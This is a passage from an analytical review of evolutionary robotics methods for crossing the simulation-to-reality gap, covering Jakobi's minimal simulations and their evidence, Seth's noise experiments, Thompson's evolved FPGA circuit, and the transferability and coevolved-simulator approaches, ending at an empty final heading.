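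Jakobi also had to allow for the gantry, which was in poor condition. The mirror was slightly warped and not quite at the right angle, so objects seemed to change shape and move upwards as the robot approached them. The rollers slid along their rails instead of rolling, with more friction in some places than in others, and the drive belts were loose. The robot often stopped completely in the middle of a run.

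He did not measure any of this in detail. Instead, he tilted the simulated camera's view by a random amount between 1 and 8 degrees in each trial, turned it by up to 3 degrees to either side, and moved each corner of the two shapes sideways by up to 5 cm. He also varied how quickly the robot responded to commands and added an error of up to 0.5 cm per second to its wheel speeds.

The changes to the view were large compared with the shapes, which in this experiment were 20 cm wide and 22.5 cm high. From 80 cm away, the tilt alone could move the point where a level pixel met the wall by almost 10 cm between trials. The triangle's base could be from 10 to 30 cm wide, and the square could be lopsided. No single real gantry would have exposed a controller to so many versions of the task.

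### Two hundred runs under the disco lights

All this variation made evolution much harder. Jakobi began with the same kind of network that Harvey and colleagues had used, to compare the results directly. He abandoned it because repeated runs produced no reliable controller, and suggested that these networks were not capable of the task in such an uncertain simulation. But in their 1998 work on the same gantry task, Jakobi and colleagues evolved successful controllers with such networks, although this took 6,000 generations or more.

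As a replacement, Jakobi used a network with adjustable connection strengths that could also gain or lose neurons as it evolved. After nearly 6,000 generations, or about 12 hours of computing, he had a network with 47 neurons and input from eight camera pixels. Evaluating the same number of candidates on the gantry would have taken more than three years.

He tested this network on the real gantry with the disco lights on. The robot began each trial in one of four positions and succeeded if it ended in an area in front of the triangle that extended about 10 cm to either side and 15 cm into the arena. It succeeded in 98 of 100 trials with the triangle on the right and 97 of 100 with the triangle on the left.

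At the start of a trial, the robot turned clockwise in a tight circle. If the square came into view, the robot turned faster until the square was out of sight. When the triangle appeared, the robot stopped circling and drove towards it, correcting its course on the way.

Jakobi describes all five failures. One happened while the gantry's rails were being polished to stop the motors jamming, and his body was blocking the lights. In another, the robot drove into a wall for no apparent reason. The remaining three began at the position furthest from the triangle. In each, the robot missed the triangle on its first turn, had to go round again and ran out of time, though in two it was already on its way to the triangle. The equipment also broke down several times, so somebody had to watch the tests throughout and restart them where they had stopped.

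The new controller clearly did better than the ones from 1994, which were correct about 80% of the time in favourable light and failed under the disco lights. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of randomising the simulation, because the networks and shapes also differed. Evolving the new network also took some 600,000 evaluations, whereas the 36 hours on the hardware would have allowed only about 720, at an hour and a half per generation of 30. Harvey and colleagues might have evolved a better controller if they could have run the gantry for years, but the purpose of the simulation was to avoid such long runs.

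Jakobi and colleagues used the same method to compare four kinds of neural network, which together produced more than 50 controllers that passed a test on the real gantry. To pass, a controller had to succeed in at least 30 trials in a row under flashing lights, with the shapes in random positions relative to each other. The network from 1997 is therefore unlikely to have been a lucky exception. Jakobi and colleagues do not report how many other controllers did well in simulation but failed on the gantry, so these results don't give a success rate.

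Evolution took much longer with some kinds of network than with others. Networks with ordinary adjustable connections also needed at least 6,000 generations. The researchers had better results with GasNets, in which some neurons also release a simulated gas that changes how nearby neurons respond. One version with two gases often needed fewer than 500 generations. The researchers did only 5 to 15 runs for most network types and described their findings as preliminary.

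Although the networks were very different, all the successful controllers used one or both of two closely related strategies. In the first, the robot moves until one of two pixels is bright and the other darker. The pixels are positioned so that this happens reliably only when the robot faces the triangle. The controller evolved on the hardware in 1994 had found much the same solution. In the second, one pixel is above the other. As the robot turns towards the triangle, the lower pixel becomes bright well before the upper one, because the triangle is wider at the bottom. As it turns towards the rectangle, both become bright at about the same time.

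These strategies are some of the best evidence that controllers from a minimal simulation use only the base set. Both depend on the outline of the shapes, the paper being brighter than the wall, and the robot's own movement, all of which Jakobi had meant controllers to use, and not on the lighting, the floor or the ceiling. However, many of the controllers also used a few additional pixels, and what those contributed is less clear.

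### Eight legs and a model of good walking

The robot in Jakobi's 1998 experiment was about 30 cm long and had eight legs. Each leg had two motors, one to swing it forwards and backwards and another to raise and lower it. The robot also had four infrared sensors, as well as bumpers and whiskers that detected contact. It had to walk around, turn away from objects and back off if it hit one.

A full simulation of this robot would be very difficult to write. It would have to model what happens when two legs collide, when the belly drags along the floor while the legs are pushing, or when four legs push forwards and four push backwards. This would require many measurements of friction and motor strength, and the results might still be unpredictable. But none of these things happen when the robot walks well, and only controllers that make it walk well have to work on the real robot. Jakobi therefore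 made his model accurate for good walking and let it be inaccurate for all other behaviour.

He simplified the task in a similar way. Instead of simulating a room with objects in it, he tested how the robot moved in each of four situations. The program held the sensors at fixed values for five seconds, or for one second in the case of the bumpers and whiskers, and gave points for moving in the right direction. It calculated a single speed for the legs on each side of the robot:

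| Situation | Correct movement | Points at each step |
|---|---|---|
| No object nearby | Walk forwards | left speed + right speed |
| Object on the left | Turn right on the spot | left speed − right speed |
| Object on the right | Turn left on the spot | right speed − left speed |
| Bumper or whisker touched | Walk backwards | −left speed − right speed |

The program presented the four situations in random order without resetting the network between them, so a controller had to be able to switch from any of the movements to any other. Other combinations can occur in a real room, such as objects on both sides at once, but Jakobi judged that they would be too rare in a simple environment to matter.

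The program calculated the speed of each side by adding up the movements of its four legs. It first multiplied the distance each leg moved by a number that depended on the leg's height, from 0 for a fully raised leg to 1 for a fully lowered one. Backward movement counted as positive because it pushes the robot forwards, and forward movement counted as negative.

Suppose that two legs on one side move backwards by 0.1 while the other two swing forwards by 0.1. If all four are at half height, the contributions cancel out and the speed is zero. If the pushing legs are lowered to 0.8 and the swinging legs are raised until they count for only 0.2, the speed is

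0.1 × (0.8 + 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.2) = 0.12

With the pushing legs fully down and the others fully up, it is 0.2, the highest value possible for these movements.

The calculation is physically wrong for a leg that is halfway up, because a real leg in the air does not push the robot, however low it is. But a controller gets the highest speed by keeping its pushing legs on the ground and lifting the others as high as they will go. A real robot has to walk this way too, and legs lifted that high do not count in the model either. The model's error therefore matters less as a controller gets closer to good walking.

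The unrealistic part of the model also gives clumsy controllers a partial score. Raising a swinging leg a little higher always increases the speed a little, so small improvements in the score lead towards a proper walk.

A model like this is safe only if its mistakes do not give bad walking a high score. The height rule discourages controllers from dragging legs along the ground in the wrong direction, but it would not stop a robot from falling over or sliding on its belly. Jakobi therefore added two simple checks based on the four lowest legs, which the program treated as supporting the robot. The program deducted a few points for instability if the robot's centre of gravity was not above the area between the feet of these legs. It also deducted points if the four legs were not low enough to keep the belly off the floor.

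The model is partly inaccurate even for good walking. For example, it adds up the contributions of the pushing legs, so two legs move their side twice as fast as one, whereas a real body moves only as far as its feet carry it. The model predicts the direction of movement better than the speed. That was enough for this task, because the robot only had to move in the right direction as fast as it could.

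### Why this simulation had no added variation

According to his method, Jakobi should now have varied the model from trial to trial, but he randomized only the order of the four situations. He fixed the maximum speed of the legs at one full turn per second after a very rough measurement.

He gives two reasons. First, the model of good walking was close enough to reality that the robot could still meet the definition of the task despite the differences, since a robot that walks more jerkily or quickly than in simulation is still walking. Second, the program's sensors were so simple, with only a few fixed values, that he thought a controller had nothing else to depend on.

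The first reason is sound for a task with such a lenient standard, but the second is not entirely right. Each situation lasted exactly five seconds, whereas situations in a real room have no fixed length. When something touched the bumpers, their signal lasted only one second, and the network had to keep the robot walking backwards without it for the other four. In Jakobi's example, the robot backed away for most of the five seconds and then paused just before the end. The network may well have adjusted its timing to the length of the test. This was probably harmless, because it hardly matters whether a robot backs away from an obstacle for four seconds or for six. But for a task that depended on timing, the length of the situations would have needed to vary.

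The experiment therefore tests the idea of modelling only successful behaviour, and provides little evidence about whether randomising a simulation keeps controllers from exploiting it. Jakobi relied much more on variation in the Khepera and gantry experiments.

### What happened on the eight-legged robot

The controller was a network of eight identical circuits, one for each leg, with connections between the circuits of neighbouring and opposite legs. Sensor signals could switch connections inside these circuits on or off, which changed the pattern of steps. Because the circuits were identical, a complete controller needed only 177 numbers.

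Jakobi reports that good controllers evolved in almost every run within about 3,500 generations, which took 14 hours of computing and simulated more than 11 weeks of walking. The simulation therefore ran about 130 times faster than the robot. This speedup was much smaller than in the T-maze, but a run could still finish overnight.

With the controller he describes in detail, each leg moved exactly out of step with the one opposite when the robot walked forwards. If an infrared sensor detected an object, the legs on the far side reversed their movement, and the robot turned on the spot. If the bumpers touched something, the robot walked backwards with a similar pattern of steps.

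Jakobi writes that the controllers also worked on the real robot, which walked around satisfactorily, turned away from objects on both sides and backed off when it hit something. He gives no measurements to support this, explaining that the robot had no sensors to record its leg positions and that a printed paper cannot show a video. His charts show the commands sent to the motors and the speeds calculated during a simulated test. He says that the same patterns were clearly recognisable on the robot, but does not report how many controllers he tried, or the number of runs or collisions. Counting collisions during an hour of walking would not have required leg sensors. The result is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than that from the 60 trials in the T-maze or the 200 on the gantry.

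According to a footnote, a bug in an early version of the program made the penalty for instability effectively random, regardless of whether the robot was stable. Controllers evolved anyway and, to Jakobi's surprise, worked perfectly well on the real robot.

The bug may have done little harm because it affected all candidates about equally. Each test lasted 20 seconds at 16 time steps per second, or 320 steps. If the program deducted points at random on half of these steps, nearly every candidate would have received between 140 and 180 penalties, however it walked. The differences would have made the scores a little noisier without favouring any way of walking, so the bug in effect removed the stability check from the simulation.

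The robot evidently did not need the check. An eight-legged robot is hard to tip over, and the rules about leg height and belly dragging may have been enough to produce a stable walk. Jakobi was wrong to think instability important enough to model, but the mistake was harmless. Leaving out something the robot did need would have been more serious, and he could have discovered that mistake only by trying the controllers on the robot.

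## How strong the evidence is, and what the method costs

Jakobi could count successes for only two of the three robots, the Khepera and the gantry. The Khepera's T-maze network turned correctly 60 times out of 60, and the gantry network reached the triangle in 195 of 200 runs. Each figure describes a single evolved network, but the hypothesis is about what randomised simulations produce in general.

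### What 260 runs of two networks can show

The T-maze network completed 60 runs without a mistake. A network that failed 5% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of doing that, so the T-maze network's true failure rate was probably lower than 5%, at least in the corridors Jakobi built. By similar reasoning, the gantry network's true success rate was probably between 94% and 99%.

The runs of these two networks establish much less about the method. If only half of the controllers that do well in a minimal simulation also worked on the robot, Jakobi would still have had a one-in-four chance of picking two that did, and a thousand more runs of the same two networks would not change that. He describes both as typical of what his simulations produced, but he does not report trying any others. The 50 or more successful controllers from the later gantry work make luck an unlikely explanation,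 but they do not give a success rate.

Jakobi also did not evolve networks in the same simulations with the randomisation switched off, so he could not know whether those would have failed. He called the Khepera an "ideal platform" for the test because several groups had already evolved controllers for it in simulation that worked on the real robot. But this makes the test rather weak, because if controllers often transfer to a Khepera anyway, one more success is little evidence that randomisation helped. At four hours a run, ten T-maze runs without randomisation would have taken less than two days. The false wall behind the robot at the junction was an obvious place to look for a difference.

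The gantry experiments at least allow a comparison with earlier failures, since no controller evolved on the hardware could cope with the flashing lights. But Jakobi had abandoned the 1994 type of network, so his successful network differed from the earlier ones in its architecture, its genetic encoding and the number of evaluations used to evolve it, as well as in having evolved in a randomised simulation. Any of these differences could account for part of the improvement.

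The experiments show that a very crude simulation can produce a controller that works on a real robot, even on a difficult visual task. That was worth showing, because Mataric and Cliff had given good reasons to doubt it. The experiments do not show that randomisation caused the controllers to work on the real robot. Jakobi concludes that they "together provide some evidence for the hypothesis", which seems about right.

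### The same task with high and low noise

Anil Seth (1998), in *Noise and the Pursuit of Complexity*, made much of the missing comparison. Seth, who was also at Sussex, took the task from Floreano and Mondada's ten-day experiment with a real Khepera. The robot drives around a walled arena with a lamp in one corner, where the floor is black. Whenever it crosses the black area, its simulated battery fills up at once, and if the battery runs out, the trial ends. At each step outside the black area, the robot scores

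Φ = V × (1 − i)

where V is its speed and i the reading of its most active infrared sensor. The formula does not reward recharging, but a robot that recharges lasts longer and collects more points. The network had twelve inputs (eight infrared sensors, two light sensors, one floor sensor and the battery level), five hidden neurons and two motor outputs.

Seth built a minimal simulation by Jakobi's method and ran it in two versions. The high-noise version had a lot of random error during each trial. Between trials, it also varied the size of the arena and the charging area, the light sensors' field of view and the noise levels. The low-noise version had very little error during trials and changed nothing between them. Each candidate had twelve trials.

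Equally fit controllers evolved in the high-noise and low-noise versions of the simulation. Seth built an arena from wooden walls and a torch, and tested the best high-noise controllers there on real Khepera robots. They consistently worked without adjustment, and the robots followed much the same paths as in simulation. Very occasionally a robot hit a wall, but it could normally recover and still recharge in time. The low-noise controllers did not transfer effectively.

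To find out why, Seth examined six controllers of each kind in simulation. When he removed the black floor, the high-noise robots drove to where it had been and moved around in that area. When he removed the lamp, they soon began to circle. Neither change had much effect on the low-noise robots, which had evolved to ignore the light and the floor and only drive straight and turn at walls. This is enough in a predictable arena because the resulting path keeps passing through the charging corner. The 1995 robot that turned exactly 90 degrees each time used a similar strategy. Both strategies fail on a real robot because small errors in turning add up until the path misses the corner.

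Seth also compared one low-noise and one high-noise robot with the walls removed and the charging area extended to a full circle around the lamp. With no walls to make it turn, the low-noise robot reached the area "just once" over a series of runs. The high-noise robot also did worse than usual, but it found the area considerably more often than the low-noise robot, and in some runs it returned more than once.

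The networks differed in the same way. Seth sent brief signals into selected inputs and recorded how the hidden neurons responded. In the high-noise networks, significantly more hidden neurons responded strongly to the light sensors and the battery level. The low-noise networks seemed to rely more on infrared, but that difference was not significant.

This is better evidence for randomisation than Jakobi's own tests, because the task, the network and the fitness function were the same in both groups. But Seth doesn't report how many controllers he tried on the real robot or how often they recharged. The groups also differed in both the noise during trials and the variation between trials. The 1995 experiment had already suggested that too little noise during trials harms transfer, and Seth writes that he expected the low-noise controllers to fail. A third group, with realistic noise but the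 same arena and sensors in every trial, would have shown the added effect of variation between trials, which was the part of the method that was new with Jakobi.

### Whether noise makes behaviour more complex

Seth was mainly interested in a different claim, that noise promotes complex behaviour. Here he calls a controller complex if it responds to more kinds of input and combines them. All six high-noise controllers were complex in this sense, and none of the six low-noise ones were. If noise made no difference, dividing the twelve controllers at random into two groups of six would put all the complex ones in the high-noise group only once in 924 times.

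The effect probably depends on the task, because noise favours robust strategies, whether simple or complex. In the homing task, the simplest strategy is fragile, so noise rules it out and a more complicated one becomes the best available. On the gantry, heavy randomisation led to strategies that compared just two pixels, because a simple strategy was also robust. Seth notes that a more specific fitness function might have produced complex behaviour without noise.

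High noise also made evolution faster. The best robots reached the maximum lifetime in fewer generations than with low noise, and a run took about an hour of computing. Seth speculates that noise smooths the fitness landscape. A population that has settled on driving straight and turning at walls has to get worse before it can get better, but if noise makes that strategy score badly from the start, the population never settles on it. On the gantry, however, randomisation made evolution much slower. It may speed up a search only when the population would otherwise settle on a fragile strategy.

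### What the designer has to know

A designer who uses Jakobi's method has to know before the first run which interactions between robot and world are enough for the task. Jakobi, for example, left momentum out of the Khepera simulation because the robot is so light that he could treat the effect as one more small inaccuracy that robust controllers would tolerate. He included it for the heavy gantry and varied its strength from trial to trial. He knew from working with the robots which ones needed a momentum term, but his guidelines do not specify this.

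People other than Jakobi have applied the method successfully. Meyer, Husbands and Harvey's survey *Evolutionary robotics* describes a football-playing Khepera that Smith evolved in a minimal simulation in 1997. Its network received 16 visual inputs from a simple camera and a reading from a crude compass. The real robot found the ball and pushed it into the goal as successfully as in simulation. But Smith later wrote a paper with Jakobi, and Seth thanks Jakobi for help with the robots, so their successes don't show that a stranger could apply the method from the published guidelines.

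Jakobi thought it too early to say whether the interactions that future robots need will be simple enough to model, but he had two reasons for hope. Research on insects suggested that they often achieve complex behaviour through simple interactions with their surroundings, and controllers that depend on complicated interactions may need too much computation to run in real time anyway. Both reasons suggest that a small base set often exists, but the designer still has to find it, and an engineer may not guess the solution an insect uses.

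Adam Stanton, in *Stochastic Ontogenesis in Evolutionary Robotics*, tested a method that spares the designer from deciding which parts of the simulation to vary. He randomised the controller instead of the simulated world. Each time the program built a neural network from a genetic string, it added a small random number to every weight, so a candidate could score well consistently only if many slightly different versions of it did the task.

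A simulated four-legged robot had to climb over a wall and walk to a target. Stanton ran evolution 20 times for each condition, with 5,000 generations per run, and then tested the best controllers with friction that changed at random between tests, as a stand-in for the reality gap. The controllers that evolved with random weights did about as well as before, while those that evolved without them did significantly worse. In the most direct comparison, a randomly chosen result from the first group beat one from the second about 76% of the time.

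The published p-values, some below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, overstate the certainty. The rank test Stanton used cannot give a p-value much below 10⁻¹¹ when comparing 20 runs with 20 runs, so Stanton must have treated the many tests of each controller as independent. An effect of 76% across 20 runs is still substantial.

Stanton claims only that the method may replace Jakobi's variation for base set robustness. He has not shown that it produces base set exclusive controllers, and there is good reason to doubt that it would. If a simulated wall is invisible from a certain angle, changing the weights does not make it visible. Random weights would discourage a strategy that needs precise aim to exploit this fault, but not one that can exploit it without precise aim and still score well. To prevent that, someone would still have to notice the fault and vary it, or vary it by chance.

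### How much variation evolution can tolerate

Too much variation stops reliably fit controllers from evolving, but a designer can't easily tell when that limit has been reached. In the gantry experiments, each run took hours, and a failed run could also mean that the network was unsuitable or the run was too short. Jakobi blamed the networks, although the same kind later succeeded.

Carvalho and Nolfi (2022), in *The Role of Morphological Variation in Evolutionary Robotics*, proposed a way to measure how close a run is to the limit. They score every candidate in the population twice and compare the two rankings. If s is the number of candidates, and r₁ and r₂ are a candidate's ranks in the two evaluations, the impact of the variation is the average over all candidates of

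|r₁ − r₂| / (s − 1)

With no variation, the rankings are identical and the average is 0. If the scores are pure luck, the average is about one third. In a population of 40, for example, the average candidate would move about 13 of a possible 39 places by chance, as from first to fourteenth. As the average approaches one third, selection picks parents almost at random.

Carvalho and Nolfi tried this on five simulated robots that had to walk or hop, with ten runs for each condition. Evolution still worked when variation changed the candidates' rankings a great deal, and it worked much better with random errors in the motor commands at every step than with differences in the robot's starting posture. Robots evolved with variation often did better even in tests without any, which fits Seth's and Stanton's results. Scoring each candidate more times, the usual remedy for noisy scores, did not always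 help.

Motor errors that change at every step partly cancel out over a trial of up to 1,000 steps, while an awkward starting posture can spoil the whole trial. Jakobi's method depends on differences that last for a whole trial, so it may need the kind of variation that evolution tolerates less well. However, Carvalho and Nolfi did not vary the simulated physics, though they see no reason to expect other kinds of variation to have very different effects.

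A designer could use their measure to stop raising the variation once the ranking is nearly random, but not to find out how much variation the real robot requires. Neither they nor Stanton tested a controller on a real robot, so both studies concern robustness in simulation, which is only part of what Jakobi's hypothesis predicts. Meeden did transfer her controllers to a real Khepera, where they performed much worse. But she varied only the sensor noise in an otherwise fixed simulation, so her experiment tests the older advice about noise, not Jakobi's method.

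### A circuit that depended on its chip

A small base set also makes evolution less likely to discover something useful that the designer overlooked, a drawback that Meeden notes in *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*. The best-known example of such a discovery comes from electronics.

Adrian Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a field-programmable gate array, a chip of small logic cells whose connections a computer can change by loading a string of bits. Thompson wanted a circuit that would tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by putting out 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally give such a circuit a clock, or at least a resistor and a capacitor, to time the waves. Thompson allowed only 100 cells in one corner of the chip. Each cell passes on a signal in a few nanoseconds, around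 100,000 times faster than the waves the circuit had to time, and many people thought the task impossible.

Every candidate ran on the real chip. The computer loaded a string of 1,800 bits, played ten half-second bursts of two tones in random order and scored the circuit by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. With 50 candidates per generation and about five seconds for each, 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. In the first generation, the best circuit put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. Later circuits produced waveforms that Thompson thought would look "utterly absurd to a digital designer", and by about generation 4,100 the output was perfect as far as he could see on an oscilloscope.

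Thompson then tested which cells the circuit needed by holding their outputs at 0 or 1 and checking whether it still worked. Only 32 cells were needed. Some cells could not be fixed in this way without harming the circuit, even though no connected path led from them to the output. Fixing one of these disrupted the circuit severely. He suggested that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

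A minimal simulation would almost certainly not have produced this circuit. A designer who modelled the cells as logic gates would have left out any influence between unconnected cells. It would also have been reasonable to randomise the cells' delays, since they differ from chip to chip, but this could have removed the circuit's only means of measuring time.

But the circuit also depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10 °C the chip had experienced during the experiment. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, it began to make mistakes. When he loaded the best circuit into a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the population was nearly perfect there, and after 100 more generations the population had fully recovered.

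### The network that was supposed to find tanks

Jakobi admits that a minimal simulation rules out discoveries like Thompson's, but he argues that a controller that can use only the relevant features has to do the task in a general way and cannot come to depend on peculiarities of the place where it evolved. He illustrates this with the story of the military network that was meant to find tanks, which he presents as fact.

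The neural net tank story is probably untrue. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects more than twenty versions, going back to the early 1990s, and traces none of them to an original report. The details vary widely. In some versions the network learned the weather, in others the time of day or how the film had been developed, and in several it was supposed to distinguish American tanks from Russian ones. The story probably began when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s whether some early research might have such a flaw.

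Laveen Kanal and colleagues at Philco-Ford did build a system at the time to recognise tanks in aerial photographs, and Kanal recalled that it worked well enough for the army to classify the final reports. In preparatory studies, the group had already considered how to remove differences in overall brightness from the pictures, so it had anticipated the mistake in the legend.

Jakobi's own laboratory had a documented case of the kind of dependence he meant, so he did not need the legend. The controllers that Harvey and colleagues evolved on the gantry worked only under certain lighting.

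Whether the restriction helps depends on where the machine has to work. If a circuit will stay on one chip at a steady temperature, its dependence on that chip does no harm and may save many cells. A robot that has to work in any building, or a design for thousands of chips, needs generality more.

Thompson planned to evolve circuits by scoring every candidate on about ten chips at once, taken from different batches, kept at different temperatures and run at different voltages. Like Jakobi's simulations, this would penalise circuits that depend on one particular set of conditions, but circuits could still use any physical effect that all the chips share, including effects nobody had thought of. Thompson was not certain it would work, since ten chips cannot cover every combination of conditions. Every evaluation would also have to run on real hardware, which is much easier for a chip test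 that takes five seconds than for a robot that has to drive through a maze.

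## Methods that measure the reality gap instead of masking it

A laboratory that cannot test every candidate controller on its robot can usually test ten. Ten tests are too few to evolve a controller, but they may be enough to show where the simulator is wrong. Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux in Paris used such tests to predict which controllers their simulator would get wrong, so that evolution could avoid those controllers. Josh Bongard and Hod Lipson at Cornell University used such tests to correct the simulator, an approach Brooks had suggested in 1991.

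### The gap on one four-legged robot

The Paris group worked with the four-legged robot whose fitness landscapes they had mapped. Each of its eight motors followed a sine wave once per second:

angle = 75° × (±p₁ − p₂ × sin(2πt − φ))

The parameter p₁ sets the robot's posture, and p₂ sets the size of its leg swings. The sign of p₁ differs between the two diagonal pairs of legs, and φ makes the lower joint of each leg move a quarter of a cycle after the upper one. Evolution only had to find the values of p₁ and p₂, both between 0 and 1, that took the robot furthest in ten seconds.

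*Crossing the Reality Gap* reports results from the usual method of evolving gaits in simulation and then running the best ones on the real robot. Over ten runs, the best gaits covered an average of 1,294 mm in simulation but only 411 mm in reality. The standard deviation was 55 mm in simulation and 425 mm in reality, so evolution found high-scoring gaits every time, but how far they carried the real robot depended largely on luck. The simulator modelled the contact between feet and floor too crudely to reproduce slipping, so any gait that relied on slipping or complicated gripping behaved differently on the robot.

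The researchers tested 5,500 gaits on the robot to draw the maps. This took more than 15 hours of walking, not counting the time between tests, and the controller had only two parameters. Nobody could map a neural network with hundreds of weights this way.

### Predicting where the simulator is wrong

The transferability approach gives every candidate a second score besides its fitness, an estimate of how well the simulator reproduces its behaviour. For gaits that had run on the robot, the researchers measured the mismatch, or disparity, directly. They recorded the robot's path with motion capture and summed the squared distances between corresponding points on the real and simulated paths.

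For all other gaits, they predicted the disparity from the few they had measured. They described each gait by three numbers from its simulated run: the distance covered, the average height of the robot's centre and its final heading. The predicted disparity of a new gait is a weighted average of the measured ones,

D = Σ wₖDₖ / Σ wₖ

where the weight wₖ is larger the more closely the new gait resembles tested gait k. Suppose, as an invented example, that the robot has tried a hopping gait with a disparity of 900 and a shuffling gait with a disparity of 50, and that the weights are 1 divided by the squared distance. A new gait one unit away from the hopping gait and three from the shuffling gait then has a predicted disparity of 815. If the distances are the other way round, the prediction is 135.

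The researchers used NSGA-II, a standard multi-objective algorithm, to evolve gaits with high simulated fitness and low predicted disparity. NSGA-II keeps the two scores separate and counts one candidate as better than another only if it is at least as good on both and better on one. The population can therefore include fast gaits that may not transfer, slow ones that probably will, and many in between.

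A run had a population of 40 candidates and lasted 200 generations. Every 20 generations, the researchers took the candidate that differed most from the rest, tested it on the robot and added its measured disparity to the model. At the end, they chose the fastest gait whose predicted transferability was above a set threshold. The run scored about 8,000 candidates in simulation and about ten on the robot, with less than two minutes of walking in total on the robot.

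Predicting the simulator's errors may be easier than predicting the robot's performance. A model that predicts how far a gait will carry the robot has to capture the mechanics of the legs, which is hard to learn from ten tests, whereas a simple threshold may be enough to recognise a gait that the simulator gets wrong. For example, simulated robots sometimes leap unrealistically into the air when they hit the ground, and a threshold on body height can detect this. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis (2017), in *20 Years of Reality Gap*, add that some effects are missing from a simulator altogether. If air resistance was never programmed, adjusting the simulator's settings won't produce it.

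### How far the robot walked after ten tests

The researchers compared their approach with three other ways of using a robot. The first evolved gaits directly on the robot, with 20 tests. The second evolved gaits in simulation and then improved them with ten steps of local search on the robot. The third used robot tests to train models that predicted fitness itself.

Gaits from the transferability approach travelled furthest on the real robot, and their lead was statistically significant. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis put the difference between the distances covered in simulation and in reality at less than 10% for these gaits, compared with more than 100% for the best gaits from simulation alone. Local search improved the simulated gaits, but they remained much worse than the transferability gaits. The models that predicted fitness did not do significantly better than evolution on the robot.

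The approach found gaits that the simulator reproduced well, but they were somewhat slower than the fastest possible. The best possible distance was about 1,500 mm both in simulation and in reality. The approach will also tend to miss a gait that works on the robot but not in the simulator, because such a gait scores badly on both goals.

This was an easy problem, as the researchers acknowledge, because there were only two numbers to find and many good gaits. They report similar results from a second experiment modelled on Jakobi's T-maze, but neither task shows how many robot tests a much larger controller would need.

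Selection can also exploit errors in the disparity model. If the model describes gaits only by their distance, height and heading in simulation, it must predict the same disparity for two gaits that match on all three, even if one depends on an unrealistic grip. When only one of them has been tested on the robot, the model applies that result to both, so it can underestimate the disparity of the unrealistic gait or overestimate that of the other. More tests won't separate the two without an added descriptor that distinguishes them. The gait chosen at the end may also never have been tested on the robot, so it makes sense to try it there before relying on it.

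### Whether the comparison is fair to Jakobi

Mouret, Koos and Doncieux object that Jakobi gave no general method for choosing what to randomise and how, so his technique often takes many experiments and much fine-tuning. The objection is partly right, because Jakobi gave general steps but no procedure for finding the implementation aspects.

They also say that it is hard to know how to add noise when evolving gaits for legged robots. Jakobi's own walking simulation used hardly any noise. He relied on a purpose-built model of good walking instead of adding noise to a standard physics simulator. (They describe his robot as six-legged, but it had eight legs.)

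None of the alternatives described above used a randomised simulation. The group's longer journal article also included a noise-based method inspired by Jakobi's, but outperforming that method would not show that the transferability approach outperforms a minimal simulation. A fair test would apply Jakobi's full method to this robot and count the designer's time. Jakobi's method needs no robot tests during evolution, but it can take a lot of expert work, which a budget of ten robot tests does not account for.

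A minimal simulation might still have performed worse on the Paris robot, because balance and slipping determined whether many of its gaits worked. It is much less obvious which few interactions a designer should have modelled for this robot than for Jakobi's eight-legged robot, which hardly needed a model of balance.

### Correcting the simulator from the robot's own readings

Bongard and Lipson evolved controllers and simulators in turn. Bongard and Lipson (2005), in *Nonlinear System Identification Using Coevolution of Models and Tests*, applied the following loop to a four-legged robot:

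1. Evolve 100 neural networks for 30 generations in the current simulator, scoring each by how far the simulated robot moves forward.
2. Run the best network once on the target robot and record its sensor readings.
3. Evolve 100 versions of the simulator for 30 generations, scoring each by how well it reproduces the recorded readings for every network tried so far.
4. Go back to the first step with the best simulator and a new random population of networks.

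Each version of the simulator specified 17 parameters, the masses of nine body parts and the time lags of eight sensors. The experimenters chose these because they thought them important for walking and likely to be wrong in the simulator.

The readings were hard to compare because even two nearly identical robots soon move differently. *Automated Robot Function Recovery after Unanticipated Failure or Environmental Change* (Bongard and Lipson, 2004) gives an example in which one motor was 10% weaker than normal on one robot and 20% weaker on another. Readings from the same sensor stayed close for about 250 time steps and then drifted apart. Readings from a robot with an unrelated fault diverged after about 50. Bongard and Lipson therefore compared only the first 20 of 1,000 steps, before small differences had time to grow.

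In the 2005 experiment, the first network moved the target robot only about half as far as the simulated one, averaged over 50 runs. After about five rounds of the loop, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The loop estimated most of the sensor lags accurately but had trouble with the masses, which affect the readings only indirectly. Lipson, Bongard and colleagues (2006), in *Evolutionary Robotics for Legged Machines*, note that the corrected simulators captured well only the aspects of the world that mattered for the task. Jakobi wanted the same from a simulation, but he relied on the designer to identify those aspects.

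The loop saves robot time by using more computing. Each new version of the simulator has to replay every network tried so far, so a run of 20 rounds could need up to 690,000 simulated trials for 20 trials on the target robot.

However, the target robot in this experiment was also a simulation. It differed from the starting simulator only in the 17 numbers that the loop could change, so a perfect correction was always possible. A real robot also differs in ways that those numbers don't cover. The 2004 work on damage, which usually restored the robot's ability to walk after four trials, used a simulated robot too.

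The Cornell group later ran a version of the loop on a physical robot with four legs and eight motorised joints. This time the program had to work out how the robot's parts were connected. It kept 15 candidate models and searched for the movement on which their predictions differed most, because its result would rule out the most candidates. The robot made that movement, and the program refitted the models.

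After 16 movements, 13 of 30 runs had found the correct body plan, compared with 7 and 8 of 30 for two versions of the program that chose movements at random. With so few runs, the difference could be chance. The researchers then evolved 30 gaits in the best model and ran them on the robot. It clearly tended to move forward, though not exactly as predicted. When they removed part of a leg, the program estimated the length of what remained with an average error of 2.2 cm, compared with 4.6 and 5.6 cm with random movements. The refitted model also produced a gait that worked with the shortened leg.

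This is much stronger evidence than a simulated target provides, but more than half of the runs ended with the wrong body plan. The researchers picked the best run by how well its models agreed with one another. Agreement was only a rough guide to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.425 between disagreement and error. Models that all leave out the same effect can agree perfectly and still be wrong.

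### What each method needs and which errors it misses

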